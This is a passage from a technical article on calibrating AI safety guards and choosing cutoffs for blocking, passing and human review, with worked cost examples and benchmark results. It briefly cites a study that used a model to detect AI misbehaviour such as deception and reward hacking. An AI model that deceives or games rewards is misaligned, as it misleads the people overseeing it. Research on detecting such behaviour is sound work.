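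The experiments covered two binary classification tasks, telling malicious program files from benign ones in a data set of nearly 20 million files and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The table shows the error with a single calibrator and, in brackets, the change in error from using one calibrator per predicted class.

| Method | Malware, ECE | Malware, class-wise ECE | Reviews, ECE | Reviews, class-wise ECE |
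|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.0032 (−15%) | 0.0058 (−33%) | 0.019 (−5%) | 0.112 (+15%) |
| Beta calibration | 0.0022 (−6%) | 0.0027 (−6%) | 0.015 (+30%) | 0.135 (+1%) |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0003 (+0.3%) | 0.0004 (+0.5%) | 0.060 (+2%) | 0.137 (0%) |
| Histogram binning | 0.0003 (0%) | 0.0004 (0%) | 0.113 (0%) | 0.142 (0%) |

"ECE" here means the ECE on confidence, and the class-wise ECE is equivalent to the ECE on the harm score. The second temperature can correct errors that cancel in the ECE on confidence, which would explain why it helped more on the class-wise measure.

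A flexible calibrator of the harm score already treats flags and passes separately, because they have different scores. On the malware data, isotonic regression without a split left about a tenth as much class-wise error as temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each predicted label. Splitting the data doesn't change histogram binning if a bin edge lies at the threshold, as it does with 20 bins of equal width. It changes isotonic regression only where the method would otherwise merge scores from both sides of the threshold.

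Recalibration can correct flags and passes separately only if the calibrator takes the harm score as input. Panchenko and colleagues also fitted calibrators to confidence alone, which is 0.9 both for a flag with a harm score of 0.9 and for a pass with a harm score of 0.1. With isotonic regression on the malware data, this raised the usual ECE, which is computed on confidence, by just 13%, but made the class-wise ECE about 14 times as high.

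The results on reviews are harder to trust. Isotonic regression and histogram binning should bring the class-wise ECE close to zero when the calibration and test data are alike, but it stayed near 0.14, which is too large to be sampling noise. The two sets may have contained different shares of positive reviews, which would make the scores too high or too low for both predicted labels. Whatever the cause, the 15% increase is weak evidence against using two temperatures.

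Splitting by predicted label is more useful for models with many classes, since the confidence in the top class doesn't show which class it is. On scanned documents of 16 types, the split cut the ECE by 27% with temperature scaling and by 36% with beta calibration.

### How many labels does each side need?

Gupta and Ramdas combine the split with histogram binning and prove a guarantee for it. They divide the labelled cases by predicted label, then sort each group into bins of at least $k$ cases. Whatever the data look like, the expected top-label ECE on new cases from the same source is at most about

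$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2k}}$$

With 50 cases per bin, this limit is 0.10. They recommend between 50 and 150.

Recalibration works better for the rarer verdict when the number of cases per bin is fixed, rather than the number of bins. If an operator labels 1,000 cases and 100 of them are flags, bins of 50 cases give two bins for flags and 18 for passes. Gupta and Ramdas tried this on a data set of seven forest types, where the model predicted one type for only 183 of 40,671 calibration cases. With 100 cases per bin, that type got a single bin, and the calibration error was fairly even across the types. With 50 bins for every type, the error was higher for the rare ones.

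Recalibrating with too many bins can make calibration worse. On CIFAR-100, Gupta and Ramdas had about 50 calibration images per class and used 15 bins, so each bin held about three images. The top-label ECE of their four networks rose from 0.103–0.127 to 0.129–0.145. On CIFAR-10, with ten times as many images per class, ECE fell from 0.023–0.029 to 0.018–0.021.

For a guard's passes, even 150 cases per bin may be far too few. If 0.5% of the passes in some range of scores are harmful, a bin of 50 will contain no harmful cases 78% of the time. Binning then gives every message in that range a harm score of zero. This satisfies the guarantee, because an error of 0.005 is well below 0.10, but it hides the risk. Passes need much larger bins, or a method such as Platt scaling that uses all the labels together.

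Separate calibrators are useful to an operator who has labelled only flags. The operator can correct the flags' scores and leave the passes' scores unchanged until they have audited some passes. A single curve fitted to flags would also change the passes' scores, with no evidence that those changes were right.

### Recalibration can change which cases people review

Operators often send the least confident verdicts to a person. Recalibrating with a single temperature doesn't change which verdicts these are, because confidence depends only on the distance of $z$ from zero, and dividing every distance by the same number preserves their order.

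Two temperatures keep the order within the flags and within the passes, but they reorder flags against passes. A flag with log-odds $z_f$ comes before a pass with log-odds $z_p$ in the review queue if

$$\frac{z_f}{|z_p|} < \frac{T_{\text{flag}}}{T_{\text{pass}}}$$

Suppose the flags need a temperature of 3 and the passes need no correction:

| Message | Original confidence | Place in queue | New confidence | New place |
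|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass scored 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Pass scored 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Flag scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Flag scored 0.99 | 0.99 | 4 | 0.82 | 3 |

A reviewer with time for two messages would originally have read both passes, but now reads one flag and one pass. Platt scaling and the more flexible methods can also reorder the queue, because shifting the scores makes flags less confident and passes more confident, or the reverse.

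Reviewers find more mistakes with the new order if the correction is right. In the 10,000-message example, the 600 flags scored 0.70 and the 1,000 passes scored 0.30 all have a confidence of 0.70, so reviewers who can read only 1,000 of these 1,600 messages have to choose at random and will find about 350 wrong verdicts. After correction with the two temperatures in the earlier table, the flags have a confidence of 0.57 and the passes 0.69. The reviewers then read all 600 flags first, followed by 400 passes, and find 440 wrong verdicts.

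However, the two methods find different mistakes. Reviewers catch about 225 false alarms and 125 missed harmful messages with the random choice, compared with 360 false alarms and only 80 missed messages with the new order. Better calibration has moved the reviewers' time from passes to flags, which an operator who worries more about missed harm may not want.

### What happened when researchers recalibrated guards

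Hu fitted one temperature to each of the six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag, using half of the items, and measured the ECE on the other half. Averaged over 20 random splits, the results were:

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
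| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

All the temperatures are well above 1, so the models were badly overconfident overall. A single temperature is suited to correcting that, but the table doesn't show how much calibration error remains for flags and for passes.

For Llama-3.1-8B, scaling cut the gap between the flags' average score and their precision from at least 37 percentage points to at most 15. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so the model's average confidence after scaling is at most 0.536 + 0.118 = 0.654. Since 88.6% of its verdicts are flags and no confidence is below 0.5, the flags' average score is at most 0.67, down from at least 0.89. Their precision is still 0.52.

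A low ECE wouldn't make this model useful. If it kept its verdicts but scored every item 0.5, its ECE would be only 0.036, lower than after temperature scaling. Changing the model helped much more. Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another company had trained to reason before answering. Its error rates imply a precision of 0.83 and a false omission rate of 0.20, compared with 0.52 and 0.34 for the original.

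Dedicated guards improved less in the audit by Liu and colleagues. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other sets. Each guard's average ECE over the five sets that contain both safe and harmful prompts fell by less than three percentage points. Temperatures fitted to data more similar to the test prompts worked better. On WildGuard's test prompts, the XSTest temperature cut Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one fitted to 100 examples from WildGuard's training data cut it to 19.9%.

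Llama Guard's error rates on those prompts imply that 93% of its flags are right but 33% of the prompts it passes are harmful. A temperature high enough to raise the passes' average score to 0.33 would probably lower the flags' scores to well below 0.93.

### Correcting a guard with a blank prompt

Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. They gave each guard a blank prompt and treated its answer as a measure of its bias. If the blank prompt has a harm score of $s_0$, the corrected score $s'$ of any other prompt follows from

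$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{1-s_0}{s_0}$$

This is Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and a shift set by one blank prompt. WildGuard gave the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies every prompt's odds of harm by 199. A prompt that originally scored 0.01 now scores 0.67, and the guard flags any prompt that originally scored above 0.005.

This large push towards "unsafe" explains why WildGuard's ECE fell on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, and rose on OpenAI's moderation set, where most prompts are safe. The table shows the same comparison for all six guards.

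| Guard | Blank prompt's probability of being safe | Odds of harm multiplied by | ECE on HarmBench | ECE on OpenAI set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 199 | 6.3% → 0.1% | 33.8% → 58.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 90 | 30.3% → 14.8% | 13.7% → 39.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 9.5 | 8.8% → 4.5% | 13.9% → 28.3% |
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 3.1 | 68.1% → 65.1% | 9.0% → 14.8% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 53.1% | 1.1 | 59.4% → 58.5% | 15.7% → 17.6% |
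| Aegis Guard, defensive | 29.4% | 0.4 | 50.5% → 58.7% | 30.2% → 15.6% |

The method shifts the first five guards' scores towards "unsafe", and all five improve on HarmBench and get worse on the OpenAI set. The defensive Aegis Guard rated the blank prompt as probably harmful, so the method shifts its scores towards "safe", and it gets worse on HarmBench and improves on the OpenAI set.

Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards, so Liu and colleagues conclude that it works well for prompts. That average includes two sets that contain only harmful prompts, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. On the five mixed sets, contextual calibration lowered the average for only two guards, Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis Guard, and it raised WildGuard's from 18.1% to 33.7%. A shift can correct flags and passes in opposite directions, but a blank prompt is a poor basis for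 choosing its size.

Their third method, batch calibration, estimates the shift from the guard's average output on a batch of unlabelled prompts. If nearly all the prompts are harmful, the method treats the guard's correct answers as bias. Batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench from 6.3% to 30.6%.

### Penalising overconfidence during training

A developer can also build calibration into the training of a guard. *UniGuard* does this with 1,000 safety cases, each written out in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. For each version of a case, the training compares the guard's confidence $c$ with $r$, the average probability it gives to the correct label on other versions of the same case. The penalty is

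$$0.2\,\max(0,\; c - r - 0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\; r - c - 0.05)^2$$

The first term penalizes overconfidence, and the second penalizes underconfidence with half the weight. Gaps of up to 0.05 carry no penalty. The penalty is 0.008 for a confidence of 0.95 with an $r$ of 0.70, and 0.004 when the two values are swapped. The researchers gave overconfidence more weight because the system acts on overconfident verdicts, while a person can review underconfident ones.

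The table shows the effect on the three unfamiliar benchmarks mentioned earlier. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it covers only the cases the guard was confident enough to decide by itself.

| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE without the penalty | 26.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| ECE with temperature scaling instead | 22.4% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| ECE with the penalty | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
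| Cases decided, without → with the penalty | 34% → 73% | 42% → 78% | 41% → 76% |
| F1 on those cases, without → with | 0.88 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.67 | 0.85 → 0.82 |

The penalty improved calibration far more than a temperature fitted to the training format did, and F1 over all cases changed by at most about two points. F1 on the decided cases fell because the guard decided many more cases, including harder ones. We would need to compare the two versions at the same share of decided cases to know which better distinguishes its mistakes from its correct answers.

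Despite the unequal weights, an overconfident flag and an equally overconfident pass receive the same penalty, because the penalty depends on confidence. However, the harm score is too high for the flag and too low for the pass. To guard specifically against missed harm, a developer could weight overconfident passes more heavily than overconfident flags.

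## Where should the cutoffs for blocking, passing and review lie?

The best cutoffs depend on how much harm false alarms and missed harmful messages do, and on how much work human review takes. Once the cutoffs are set, an error in the harm scores matters only if it puts messages on the wrong side of one, so a one-point error that does this can matter more than a 30-point error that doesn't.

### Block or pass

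Suppose software must either block a message or let it through. A false alarm costs $a$, a miss costs $m$, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a share $h$ of the messages with some score are harmful, blocking one of them costs $(1-h)a$ on average and passing it costs $hm$. Blocking is cheaper when $(1-h)a < hm$, which rearranges to

$$h > \frac{a}{a+m}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1/11, or about 0.09, if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

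*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. Then $a$ is the extra cost of blocking a benign message instead of passing it, and $m$ is the extra cost of passing a harmful one instead of blocking it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two, so an operator doesn't have to assign an absolute value to harm. They only need to decide how many benign messages they would block to stop one harmful message. If they would block up to ten, the threshold is 1/11.

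The harm from an error can also differ between cases. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of the payment. A guard could use a threshold of 0.09 for insults and 0.001 for weapons instructions, if missing such instructions is as bad as a thousand false alarms.

The rule applies to the true harm rate in live traffic, which can be very different from the score. For example, suppose a guard's scores are calibrated on a benchmark where half the cases are harmful, but only 1% of live messages are. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block messages with a true harm rate above 0.09. Under the prevalence correction described earlier, those messages score above 0.91.

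A threshold based on true harm rates never has a higher weighted error than passing everything, because it blocks messages only where blocking lowers that error. Fixed verdicts have no such guarantee. OLMo can do worse than passing everything, even when Hu weights misses ten times as heavily as false alarms. With 1% of content harmful, OLMo then has the lowest weighted error of the models, at 0.15 per item, but passing everything has a weighted error of only 0.10.

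### Adding human review

Now suppose the software can also send a message to a reviewer who is always right, at a cost of $r$. Passing is cheaper than review if $hm < r$, and blocking is cheaper than review if $(1-h)a < r$. This gives two cutoffs:

$$\text{pass if } h < \frac{r}{m}, \qquad \text{block if } h > 1 - \frac{r}{a}, \qquad \text{otherwise review}$$

When either mistake has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of $r$, the cutoffs are $r$ and $1-r$. This is the two-class form of Chow's rule (*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, 1970). If a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 10 and a review 0.25, the software should pass messages with a harm rate below 0.025, block those above 0.75 and send the rest to review.

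If a false alarm costs $a$ and a miss costs $m$, review is never worthwhile when it costs more than $am/(a+m)$, because the cutoff for passing would then be above the cutoff for blocking. With $a = 1$ and $m = 10$, that limit is about 0.91.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is beyond a cutoff. If the upper cutoff is 0.8, the software blocks a message whether its probability of being harmful is 0.88 or 0.96. They therefore replace the probability estimate with two yes-or-no classifiers, one for each cutoff.

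Reviewers' mistakes can move the cutoffs a long way. If reviewers miss 10% of harmful messages, the expected loss from reviewing a message with harm rate $h$ in the example rises from 0.25 to $0.25 + h$. The lower cutoff rises only from 0.025 to 0.028, but the upper one falls from 0.75 to 0.375. The system should then automatically block messages with a harm rate of 40%, because reviewers would let too many of the harmful ones through.

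### Which calibration errors are expensive?

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove a formula for the cost of miscalibration when there are two actions. Let $t$ be the cost-based threshold. If the score and the true harm rate are on opposite sides of $t$, each message costs an extra

$$(a+m)\,|h - t|$$

If they are on the same side, the extra cost is zero, however wrong the score is.

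In the earlier example of 10,000 messages with four scores, suppose both kinds of mistake count as 1 and there is no review. The threshold is then 0.5, so the guard blocks the 600 messages scored 0.70. Only 40% of them are harmful, so blocking them makes 360 mistakes, while passing them would make 240. The formula gives the same excess of 120, since 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 for each of the 600 messages. The other three scores are also wrong, but they lead to the right decisions.

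If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false block and there is still no review, the threshold falls to 0.09. The miscalibration then does no harm, because the guard correctly blocks everything except the 8,000 messages scored 0.02.

Adding a perfect review at 0.25 changes the result again:

| Harm score | True harm rate | Messages | Action based on score | Cheapest action | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
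| 0.02 | 0.03 | 8,000 | Pass | Review | 400 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 1,000 | Review | Review | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 600 | Review | Review | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 400 | Block | Block | 0 |

The scores of the messages that the guard originally flagged, 0.70 and 0.95, are off by 24 percentage points on average, but this doesn't change any decisions. The lowest group's scores are off by only one point, but that error leads to passing 8,000 messages that should be reviewed. Passing them lets 240 harmful messages through at a cost of 2,400, while reviewing them all would cost 2,000.

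Most of the reliability term comes from the messages scored 0.70 and almost none from those scored 0.02, so someone relying on it would focus on the wrong group. The error in the messages scored 0.02 is more serious and also much harder to detect. About 90 labels are enough to show that a harm rate of 40% is below a cutoff of 50%, with a 95% margin of error, but showing that a rate of 3% is above a cutoff of 2.5% takes about 4,500.

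Low scores aren't always the problem, though. With a miss still costing 10, a different review price can make another group the expensive one:

| Cost of a review | Cutoffs | Messages with the wrong action | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.015 and 0.85 | 400 scored 0.95, blocked instead of reviewed | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 and 0.75 | 8,000 scored 0.02, passed instead of reviewed | 400 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 and 0.60 | 600 scored 0.70, blocked instead of reviewed | 120 |
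| 0.65 | 0.065 and 0.35 | None | 0 |

An operator should therefore work out the cutoffs and then check calibration near them. Separate ECEs for flags and passes are a useful start, but they don't show whether the errors are close enough to a cutoff to matter.

### Moving the cutoffs instead of correcting the scores

An operator can also leave the scores alone and move the cutoffs. In the equal-cost example, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids the excess cost of 120. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that if the harm rate never falls as the score rises, some cutoff removes the cost of miscalibration. Finding that cutoff, like recalibrating, requires knowing the true harm rate at different scores.

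If a guard can send cases for review, it needs one cutoff for reviewing flags and another for reviewing passes, each based on labelled cases from that side. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and reviews when the probabilities are wrong, and they propose separate review thresholds for different classes.

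Neither method can separate harmful from benign messages that have the same score. In the example where both kinds of error count equally, passing the 600 messages scored 0.70 instead of blocking them reduces the errors from 360 to 240. Only a guard that could separate the 240 harmful messages from the 360 benign ones would avoid the remaining errors.

A cutoff that works on one kind of content may not work on another. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, as a detector of ten kinds of AI misbehaviour, including deception and reward hacking. Jev's expected calibration error was only 0.047 when all the benchmarks were pooled. The median for individual benchmarks was 0.168, whereas small samples alone would have produced about 0.074. The pooled error was lower because Jev's average probability was too high on some benchmarks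 and too low on others, so the errors cancelled.

Choosing a new threshold for each benchmark from ten labelled items raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. But the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels, and the new thresholds lowered F1 by 0.025 on benchmarks whose labels had been validated. Ten labels are probably too few to justify moving a threshold that already works.

Maximising F1 is also a questionable way to choose a threshold, because it implicitly fixes how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The median threshold that maximised F1 for Jev was 0.35. If the scores were calibrated, that threshold would be right only for an operator who considers a miss about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

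### When reviewers can't read everything

In the example with a review cost of 0.25, the lowest-cost policy sends 9,600 of the 10,000 messages to review, which is unrealistic because most operators have a fixed number of reviewers. Pietraszek's model for this situation, described in *MOBA* (2019), limits the share of cases sent to review and requires only the costs of the two mistakes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers another version, which automates as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them below a target.

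When reviewers can't read every message, they should read those where review prevents the most expected loss. A perfect review prevents the expected loss of the better automatic action, which is the smaller of $hm$ and $(1-h)a$. If the loss from a miss is 10, that is 0.80 per message scored 0.30, 0.60 at 0.70, 0.30 at 0.02 and 0.20 at 0.95.

The saving is greatest for messages with a harm rate of 0.09, where blocking and passing cost the same. Choosing the least confident verdicts, which are those closest to 0.5, is therefore the wrong rule when the two mistakes have different costs. The table compares three ways to choose 1,000 messages for review, if the software blocks everything else that scores 0.30 or more:

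| Reviewers read first | Scored 0.30 | Scored 0.70 | Cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest original confidence | 625 | 375 | 725 |
| Lowest confidence after correction with two temperatures | 400 | 600 | 680 |
| Largest saving | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |

Better calibration makes the confidence queue slightly worse here. It shifts reviewers towards the messages with the most uncertain verdicts, but they would prevent more loss by unblocking benign messages in the group scored 0.30.

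A capacity limit also reduces the cost of the one-point error. Suppose reviewers can read 2,000 messages at a cost of 0.25 each. Based on the scores, the operator sends them only the 1,600 messages scored 0.30 or 0.70, so they could read 400 more. Sending them 400 of the messages scored 0.02 would save 0.05 each, so the error now costs 20 instead of 400. If reviewers can read at most 1,600 messages, the error costs nothing.

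### A fixed false-alarm budget

Many operators set a limit on false alarms, such as blocking at most 1% of benign messages, rather than estimate how bad each kind of error is. To find the threshold, they score a sample of benign messages and choose a value that no more than 1% of them reach. This method needs a guard that ranks harmful messages above benign ones, but it doesn't need harmful examples, an estimate of prevalence or calibration. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order changes the threshold's value but not which messages the guard blocks.

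The sample has to resemble live benign traffic and be fairly large. With 1,000 benign messages, a measured false-alarm rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

A budget also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the four-score example, a 1% budget allows the guard to block only the 400 messages scored 0.95. It catches 320 of the 1,000 harmful messages and blocks 80 of the 9,000 benign ones. Passing the messages scored 0.70 makes sense only if a miss is less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, and each false alarm counts as 1, this policy's total loss is 6,880, compared with 3,640 for the threshold based on that ratio without review.

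The budget doesn't guarantee reliable flags either, because precision depends on prevalence. Precision is 80% for these 400 messages, but would be about 27% if 1% of all messages were harmful.

### Scores stuck at zero and one

A guard can classify well at its default threshold and still perform badly when false alarms are limited. Suppose it gives a score of exactly 1 to 80% of harmful messages and 10% of benign ones, and 0 to everything else. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then blocks the same messages. To block no more than 1% of benign messages, the operator would have to block only a random tenth of the messages scored 1, which would cut recall from 80% to 8%.

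Na found a loss of about this size in the reasoning guard mentioned earlier, which puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. That guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. ResponseGuard, which scores without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, and fitting one temperature reduced this to 1.5%. Its scores therefore leave room to move a threshold. But the two guards are built on different models, and Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

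*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) provides better evidence because it compares the same models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, a Llama model fine-tuned for safety classification caught 76.9% of harmful cases at the default threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it caught only 13.8%, while the same model without reasoning caught 40.0%. Blocking a random subset of the cases the reasoning version flagged by default would have caught about 5% at the same limit, so that version's scores contained only a little information about which flags to trust.

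To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and read the score. In one example, the score of a safe message rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The average score over all false alarms also rose steadily, but a case counts as a false alarm only if its score ends up high. The distribution of scores over all cases is therefore stronger evidence. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones.

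Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem. Using the stated confidence of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, Chegini and colleagues caught an average of 15.5% of harmful cases at the 1% limit, and none on four of the nine data sets. Stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, so many cases are tied.

Saturated scores are also a problem for cost-based cutoffs. If every score is 0 or 1, none falls between the two cutoffs, so the software never sends anything to review, however little review costs. Temperature scaling can't separate cases with identical scores. Operators should at least store log-odds instead of rounded probabilities, since 0.999 and 0.99999 both round to 1.00 but differ a hundredfold in odds.

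Averaging the scores from both modes worked better in tests on hallucination detection, where a model checks whether an answer is supported by a source. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of unsupported answers at the 1% limit without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped on this data set because it produced few false alarms at the default threshold (2.4%). The average probably does better because the score without reasoning can rank cases that reasoning leaves almost tied. Averaging requires running the model twice, but an operator could use the slower run only for cases near a cutoff.

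## Does sending uncertain cases to review reduce errors?

Sending uncertain cases to review usually reduces errors, because low-confidence verdicts are wrong more often than the rest. How much it helps depends on how well low confidence predicts a wrong verdict, and on whether reviewers judge those cases more accurately than the guard did.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that the software decides without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Sending the least confident verdicts to reviewers lowers coverage and should lower selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better.

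*Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) shows that review can push selective risk, the error rate among automatic decisions, below the error rate of the best possible classifier. It also notes that any system can do this if it reduces coverage by sending nearly every case to review.

Hu ranked the verdicts of the six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag by confidence and published the selective risk at 100%, 80% and 50% coverage. Those figures imply the following error rates:

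| Model | All verdicts | Least confident 20% | Next 30% | Most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 39% | 12% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 36% | 20% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 48% | 23% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 44% | 36% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 45% | 36% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 59% | 60% | 33.2% |

If reviewers take the least confident half of Gemma's verdicts, the error rate falls from 17.3% on all verdicts to 8.4% on the rest, and the reviewers see about three quarters of its mistakes. OLMo's error rate falls only to 24.7%, although it had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranks. Fitting a temperature wouldn't change any number in the table, because it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence.

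The less confident half of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts is wrong about 60% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of these verdicts must be flags, since the model flags 89% of all items. Its operator should raise the flagging threshold before paying anyone to review them.

OLMo's selective risk is high partly because its confidence isn't comparable across types of content. Reviewing the least confident half of each test set, instead of the least confident half overall, would lower that risk from 24.7% to 19.3%. The same change would raise Qwen2.5-7B's selective risk from 8.4% to 9.7%.

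Dedicated guards are not always better than general-purpose models at giving their mistakes low confidence. Llama Guard 3 had an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) of 0.094, compared with an average of 0.140 for the general-purpose models, but ShieldGemma's was 0.174. Na found a larger benefit for ResponseGuard, where sending the least confident half of cases to review cut the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%.

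Reviewing half of all cases takes a lot of work, though. A platform with a million messages a day would need 500,000 reviews. At a minute each, that would take about 1,000 people working eight hours a day.

### A doubtful flag is not the same as a doubtful pass

The usual rule sends every verdict with confidence below a threshold to review. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, these are the verdicts with harm scores between 0.2 and 0.8. Chow's rule gives this symmetric band when false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

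In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, this band sends the 1,600 scored 0.30 or 0.70 to review, and the software decides the other 8,400. The table shows several error rates for those 8,400.

| Error rate | No review | With the symmetric band |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts that are wrong | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Flags that are benign | 44% | 20% |
| Passes that are harmful | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Harmful messages that pass | 44% | 43% |
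| Benign messages flagged | 4.9% | 1.0% |

The overall selective risk falls by more than half, but one automatic flag in five is still wrong, and the software still passes 43% of the harmful messages that aren't sent to review. Rava and Gang (2026) warn in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* that overall selective risk can be low while the error rate is high for a class with few automatic decisions.

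Even with perfect calibration, the symmetric band would treat false alarms and missed harm as equally serious. After recalibration, the flags scored 0.95 would score 0.80, and the passes scored 0.30 would score 0.20. Both groups would then have a confidence of 0.80 and be wrong 20% of the time. A queue based on confidence would therefore give them the same priority, although reviewing the flags finds false alarms and reviewing the passes finds missed harm.

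The next table compares ways of allocating 1,000 reviews, assuming that reviewers are always right and the software's original labels stand for everything else. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 10.

| Messages reviewed | False alarms left | Misses left | Selective risk | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 440 | 8.8% | 4,840 |
| All 1,000 flags | 0 | 440 | 4.9% | 4,400 |
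| 600 flags scored 0.70 and 400 passes scored 0.30 | 80 | 360 | 4.9% | 3,680 |
| 1,000 passes scored 0.30 | 440 | 240 | 7.6% | 2,840 |

Of the three ways to use the reviewers, the one with the highest selective risk has the lowest loss. An operator who reports only selective risk could meet a 5% target by reviewing every flag and no passes, which would catch none of the messages the classifier missed.

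Separate bands for flags and passes avoid this. An operator who knows the costs can use them to set each band, and one who doesn't can still reserve part of the reviewers' time for passes. Reserving time also prevents a change in calibration from shifting all review to only flags or only passes, as the two-temperature correction did earlier.

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of choosing which comments to send to moderators for toxicity review when they could read only a limited number. Sending the comments the model was most uncertain about consistently gave better results for the moderators and the model together than sending those with the highest toxicity scores.

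### Learning which verdicts to escalate

Low confidence is only one sign that a verdict may be wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small regression model to predict whether a chat model's moderation verdict was correct. The regression model uses the chat model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it answered "inconclusive" instead of yes or no. The two inconclusive answers are for missing evidence, which sends the case to a senior reviewer, and for gaps in the policy, which someone should then update.

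On OpenAI's moderation set, the best simple rule for gpt-4o-mini used the gap in probability between its two most likely answers. The published F1 scores and review counts imply this comparison:

| | Gap between two answers | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to review, out of 900 | 331 | 148 |
| Mistakes caught, out of 150 | 117 | 105 |
| Selective risk | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The trained model reached almost the same selective risk with less than half the reviews. Results on a set of short videos were mixed, and fewer reviews aren't an improvement by themselves. For gemini-2.5-flash-lite, reviews fell from 90 to 20, but mistakes caught also fell, from about 30 to 8 out of 45.

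Bachar and colleagues overstate the savings from review. For gpt-4o-mini, they report a cost of \$38 with the trained model, compared with \$127 if the software trusted every verdict, a saving of 70%. But their formula leaves caught mistakes out of the total and then subtracts their cost as well. If we count each mistake once and keep their assumption that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as a mistake, trusting every verdict costs as much as 150 mistakes and using the trained model costs as much as 140, a saving of 7%. The calculation also treats false alarms and misses as equally costly.

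The model can also decide when to send a case to review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this in five areas, including content moderation, in *Act or Escalate?* and found that models differed markedly in how confident they had to be before acting. Replacing one model with another may therefore unintentionally change the reviewers' workload.

### A larger model as the reviewer

The reviewer can also be a more capable guard. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) tested 18 guards from four families on 10 benchmarks. A small guard judges every input and refers the uncertain ones to a larger guard. Recalibration reduced the guards' expected calibration error (ECE) from 6–28% to below 2.5% in most cases.

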